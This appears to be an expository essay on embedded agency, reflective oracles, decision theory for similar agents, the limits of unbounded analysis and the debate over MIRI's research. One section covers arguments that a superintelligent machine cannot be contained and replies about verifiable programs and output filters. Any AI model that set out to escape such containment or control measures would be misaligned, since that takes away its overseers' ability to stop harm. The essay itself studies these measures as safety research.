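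More generally, suppose the agent believes the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whether it cooperates or defects. The evidential agent values cooperating at 3q and defecting at 5 − 4q, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The causal agent always defects, because defecting gives a higher expected payoff for any fixed probability that the other player cooperates.

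Defenders of causal decision theory argue that the agent's choice has no effect on the other player's, so defecting is always better. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should account for the connection between the choices. Two exact copies with the same information will either both cooperate or both defect, so neither can get the payoff of 5 that makes defecting attractive. Their case is weaker when the players are only somewhat similar, because the agent then has to judge how strongly its choice indicates the other player's.

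A preference for short programs leads the agent to expect such similarities. Suppose the shortest program for a player is 1,000 bits long. Describing an exact copy separately would take another 1,000 bits, but an instruction to run the same program twice might take only 10. Once the first player's program is fixed, the prior gives a copy a weight of about 2^−10, or roughly one in a thousand, instead of 2^−1000. If an unrelated player would match each of the agent's moves with probability 1/2, then seeing the other player match 20 moves in a row raises the odds in favour of a copy to about 1,000 to 1.

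Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always implies some shared information between the agent's policy and its environment. Unlike FairBot, their agents can therefore cooperate without reading each other's code. The idealised agent uses a predictor called the *reflective universal inductor*, which relies on a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses include every computable universe as well as universes that contain other such agents. The agents' beliefs about each other then contain a grain of truth, so they can learn to predict one another.

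Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium to describe how these agents play. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to the others' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents respond to the actual similarities between them. Mutual cooperation between two exact copies can be an embedded equilibrium, even though the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection.

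Embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. This guarantee is limited because the agents may have false beliefs about actions they never take. Suppose two copies of an agent have both defected for 1,000 rounds, and each predicts the other accurately. To evaluate cooperating, each has to condition on an action it now considers extremely unlikely. The few hypotheses that allow for this action may imply that the other player would defect anyway. Cooperating then seems worth 0 and defecting 1, so both may keep defecting, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

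Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that combines the causal and evidential approaches. Like joint AIXI's mixture, it contains hypotheses about whole histories, but it updates their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions, so an action doesn't change the weights. A single hypothesis can still link the agent's action to another player's. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's.

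### What a shared oracle leaves out

Self-prediction deals with only part of the problem of bodily damage. The class includes a universe in which the agent acts at random after an anvil hits it, so an agent that predicts its own later actions can anticipate such damage. To avoid the first anvil, it still needs experience of similar damage or a suitable prior. The convergence theorems also assume that every agent keeps following its decision rule, so they no longer apply once an agent's hardware breaks.

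These agents also remember everything that has happened to them and weigh infinitely many hypotheses, which no agent with a finite memory can do. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more fully embedded model in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In its most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The rest of the computation can overwrite these bits, and the agent has only the memory and speed that the universe provides. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

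A computable universe can't contain a reflective oracle, so an agent with the oracle could learn to predict such a universe only from outside. A physical agent could run a program that approximates a limit-computable oracle, but it would have to act on provisional answers. In the formal models, the world doesn't change while the agent computes its next action. For an embedded agent, this computation is itself an event in the world, and the agent might be destroyed before finishing it.

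## Whether the bounds apply to agents with finite computers

No physical agent has an oracle, so the theorems matter for real agents only if part of them holds without one. Defenders of unbounded analysis often begin with the history of computer chess.

### The precedent of computer chess

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that supposedly played chess by clockwork. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation, such as those done by Charles Babbage's calculating engine, follows necessarily from the one before, but a chess position allows many moves and doesn't determine which one comes next.

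In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess on a large enough computer. A game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the tree of possible games is finite. The program labels every final position as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards through all the moves that Poe saw as an obstacle. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw otherwise.

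Shannon also suggested shortcuts for real computers, such as searching part of the tree and then counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. That required further ideas, such as ways to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Advocates of unbounded analysis accept that a practical solution can come decades after a solution in principle, but they argue that someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started on a practical program.

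*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), an essay by Nate Soares, generalised this point by dividing the open problems of AI into those that researchers could solve with unlimited computing power and those that they could not solve even then. MIRI chose to work on problems of the second kind that were already open to mathematical work, that other researchers were unlikely to solve anyway, and that people needed to solve before they could trust a machine with them.

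For example, suppose we want a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. We know a brute-force method for maximising a *score*, essentially a bounded version of AIXI. That method uses programs as hypotheses and needs only their outputs. To maximise diamond, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms inside each hypothesis, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015, nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, however large or fast the computer.

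A problem that nobody can solve with unlimited computing power can't be solved with less either, since any program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. But the solution in principle doesn't have to come first. Engineers can find a working program by trial and error and explain it later, and MIRI accepted that neural networks had become useful in this way.

MIRI answers that trial and error gives too little confidence when a failure could be disastrous. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility. This is a good reason to want a theory of how a search works, but it doesn't show that the theory should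 begin with unlimited computing power.

Oracles need less defence when they only specify which agents can predict which others. Arbital uses them this way, and doesn't suggest that one agent needs impossible computing power to predict another. A program that can run an older program to the end before acting has the same advantage over it as an agent with a stronger oracle has over one with a weaker oracle. A theorem that relies only on this advantage applies to both pairs, but one that also relies on the oracle answering instantly may not apply to the programs.

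### Mistakes that the method invites

Advocates of the method warn that a theorist can assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, a model in which an agent can simulate its successor exactly leaves out the question of how to trust a more capable successor. They treat a paper that was too easy to write as a sign of this mistake. The remedy is to state exactly what the model left out and require the next model to include it.

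A theorist can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Suppose we want AIXI to avoid dropping an anvil on its own computer, so we define the value of an action as

expected reward from the outside world + R,

where R is the expected value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. The formula looks complete, but it gives no way to calculate R. A rule that tells a chess program to choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" has the same fault.

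Advocates check for this mistake by asking whether a programmer could write the whole program for a vast computer, using no unexplained device other than the computer itself. A program with a halting oracle needs one extra device, but the oracle's definition fixes every answer it gives. The definition of a reflective oracle leaves some answers open, but Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle with the required properties exists. Nobody has given a comparable definition of R.

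A further disadvantage is that nobody can run the programs, so mistakes that a test would expose can survive.

### When an impossibility result carries over

An upper bound on what agents with a halting oracle can achieve also applies to ordinary agents, because an ordinary agent is equivalent to one that never uses its oracle. This inference requires that the goal and the environment stay the same and that an unused oracle make no difference. Foster and Young's theorem about players with random payoffs extends to ordinary agents in this way because it covers every kind of forecasting rule.

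The inference from agents with oracles to ordinary agents fails if the opponents gain the same power as the agent. No player with a halting oracle can be certain of winning matching pennies against every opponent with the same oracle. But an ordinary player can beat a simple deterministic program every time by running it to the end first. The oracle result applies to ordinary players only when their opponents are equally powerful.

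It also fails if someone else responds to the agent's power. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves the opaque box empty for every agent that has an oracle, even one that never uses it. An agent with an oracle can then get at most $1,000, while an ordinary agent can get $1,000,000. Committing to ignore what it learns wouldn't help the stronger agent here, as it could in the problem called agent simulates predictor, where the stronger agent loses the million because of how it uses its power.

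Finally, a proof that no agent succeeds in every case may have little bearing on the cases that matter, or on agents that need only be approximately right. When the funder Open Philanthropy asked experts to review MIRI's research in 2016, one reviewer doubted that the Löbian obstacle was relevant to real agents, which reason by rules of thumb more than by proof. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that if the rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He added that diagonal arguments are not specific to logic.

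The second point is correct, since a diagonal argument also defeats any predictor that always answers within a fixed time. The first is less certain, because a small inaccuracy can remove a contradiction, as in the probabilistic reflection principle. Soares agreed with another comment that agents using probabilities would probably avoid the Löbian obstacle, because people mostly trust themselves, but he wanted a theory that explained how.

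### Whether the halting problem makes superintelligence uncontrollable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply an impossibility result about all programs to AI safety. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker that determines, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm anyone.

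No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will do harm. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out some fixed harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem. The same proof works if the checker and the programs it checks all have a halting oracle.

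Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligent machine by assuming that it can simulate any program, that its input can include any program's input, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every case.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safety impossible. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose to write a program they are able to verify. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

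The theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong when it approves a program. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 programs, of which 900 are harmless, and the checker approves only those it can prove harmless. If it finds proofs for 40, it blocks the other 960, including all 100 harmful ones. It fails the definition of containment because it also blocks 860 harmless programs, but the engineer needs only one program that is both useful and provably harmless.

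Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that approximate methods can have an arbitrarily small error rate. But they argue that a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted this way, because it needs a general programming language and takes the state of the world as its input.

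CSER answers that such a machine doesn't need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but chooses which ones to carry out for a reason. We can also prove some properties of a machine that does run arbitrary programs. For example, it could pass every output through a filter that deletes one dangerous command, and we wouldn't need to predict what any program does to prove that the filter works. Real harm is much harder to define than a single command, but the halting problem doesn't cause that difficulty.

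Pearson (2016) reported a similar objection to an early version of the paper, along with Alfonseca's opinion that nobody could make sure a superintelligent AI never causes harm. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove it. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

An undecidable problem can still have solvable cases, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example shows. A *busy beaver* is a machine that prints the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No program can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021, the record for five states was a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that none of them beats the record. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligent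 machine would be harder to analyse because it would have far more states. But a large machine designed to be easy to analyse could be simpler to verify than an arbitrary small one.

### What a possibility result leaves out

The opposite inference, that what is possible with unlimited computing power is useful, can also be disputed. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that how quickly the work grows with the size of a problem often matters more than whether the problem is computable at all, because almost every problem people want to solve is computable. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps by the best known method on an ordinary computer, which grows much faster.

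Kurt Gödel raised this issue in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A program can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length, but this is impractical unless n is small. Gödel pointed out that if some method needed only about n or n² steps, a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Both methods are computable, so a theory that ignores speed doesn't distinguish between them.

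Aaronson also discusses a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. A program that looks up its replies in the table could pass for a person in a written conversation. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 conversations of 1,000 symbols, so the table could not fit in the universe. A program small enough to exist would presumably have to represent concepts, learn and reason. If so, a theory that allows unlimited computing power can leave out the abilities we want to explain.

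Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although both answers contain the same information. An agent with a halting oracle answers both questions immediately, so a model of such an agent can't describe someone who can quickly answer only one.

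Polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard of efficiency, is only a rough guide to practical speed. Aaronson notes that a method taking n^10000 steps would be far slower in practice than one taking 1.00000001^n, although only the first counts as efficient.

Soares answered a reviewer's similar complaint that MIRI's algorithms for reasoning about mathematics take exponential time. He wrote that MIRI was starting from ideals that no program can compute, such as Solomonoff's predictor, and working towards computable methods, rather than looking for practical algorithms. From that starting point, even a doubly exponential running time counts as progress, because it means the method is computable. Yudkowsky gives AIXItl and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem as examples that need only a vast but finite computer. The table shows the progress made on several of these ideas.

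| Idea with unlimited computing power | Finite version | What the finite version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's search of all chess games | Deep Blue | perfect play |
| AIXI | AIXItl | a feasible running time |
| FairBots with a provability oracle | FairBots with a limited proof search | a fast way to find the proof |
| Coherent probabilities from a halting oracle | logical induction | a useful limit on how long learning takes |
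| Players with a reflective oracle | players who stop approximating the oracle after a fixed time | any guarantee of near-best play |

Only the first row has led to a program that works well on a real computer. Chess may therefore be an unusually favourable precedent, since its rules are exact and Shannon's search was finite from the start.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the complicated parts of such results to carry over. He predicts, in a note that Soares included with his reply, that the techniques people eventually use will have very simple cores. He thinks most of the benefit comes from stating a problem clearly enough that others can see it is unsolved. Even a failed solution can do this. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an agent indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch did not work, but it replaced a vague worry with a definite mathematical problem.

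### The dispute over MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy's review was the main test of whether this research convinced outsiders. MIRI chose five of its recent results for the review, four on probabilities for mathematical statements and one on self-trust. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part. According to Open Philanthropy, they generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one exception, and compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

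One adviser objected to guarantees that hold only in the long run. A system with such a guarantee may be certain of something false at any given moment, as long as further computing would eventually correct it. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares agreed that this research was valuable, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

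Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations". It considered its assessment uncertain, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, an adviser who had also helped define reflective oracles, tended to be the most optimistic.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had found no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He considered AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor the strongest examples of this failure. He gave about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build safe AI. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

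Soares answered that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used. He thought probability theory was a better precedent, because it helps engineers understand many systems even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* added that the research is useful as part of a portfolio because it relies on assumptions that other groups don't explore. Dewey also supported funding some of it, because it might turn out to matter and few others would pay for it.

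Richard Ngo questioned in 2018 whether a simple theory of rationality exists. Physicists can define momentum exactly, but biologists have no equally exact theory of evolutionary fitness, and he suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. One reply is that a theory can remove confusion about an agent's reasoning without giving exact equations for it. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees with Ngo and thinks a mathematical theory of agents is possible, but argues that it must include limits on data and computing time from the start. Her criticism of oracles is narrower than Ngo's, and logical induction partly addresses it by considering only traders that run in polynomial time.

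Logical induction also changed Open Philanthropy's decision. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's page on its $3.75 million grant of October 2017, explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed that work very positively. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

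*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described this research as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Some of the criticism concerned the mathematics. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found problems in the proof of a paper's main theorem. Soares agreed that the proof was somewhat lax and said MIRI had since clarified it. But the main disagreement is about how much future AI systems will resemble the agents in MIRI's theorems, and the theorems can't settle this.

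### Who continues the research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mainly publicised the risks of AI. It changed its name in 2013 and made technical research its main activity. In May 2016, it added a second research programme, on machine learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares later came to believe that their past research on making AI safe had failed, and they knew of no new direction that seemed promising enough to focus on. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research.

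Other researchers have continued the theoretical work, including Wyeth and Hutter, Meulemans and colleagues, and Demski and colleagues in 2025, and Kusum in 2026.
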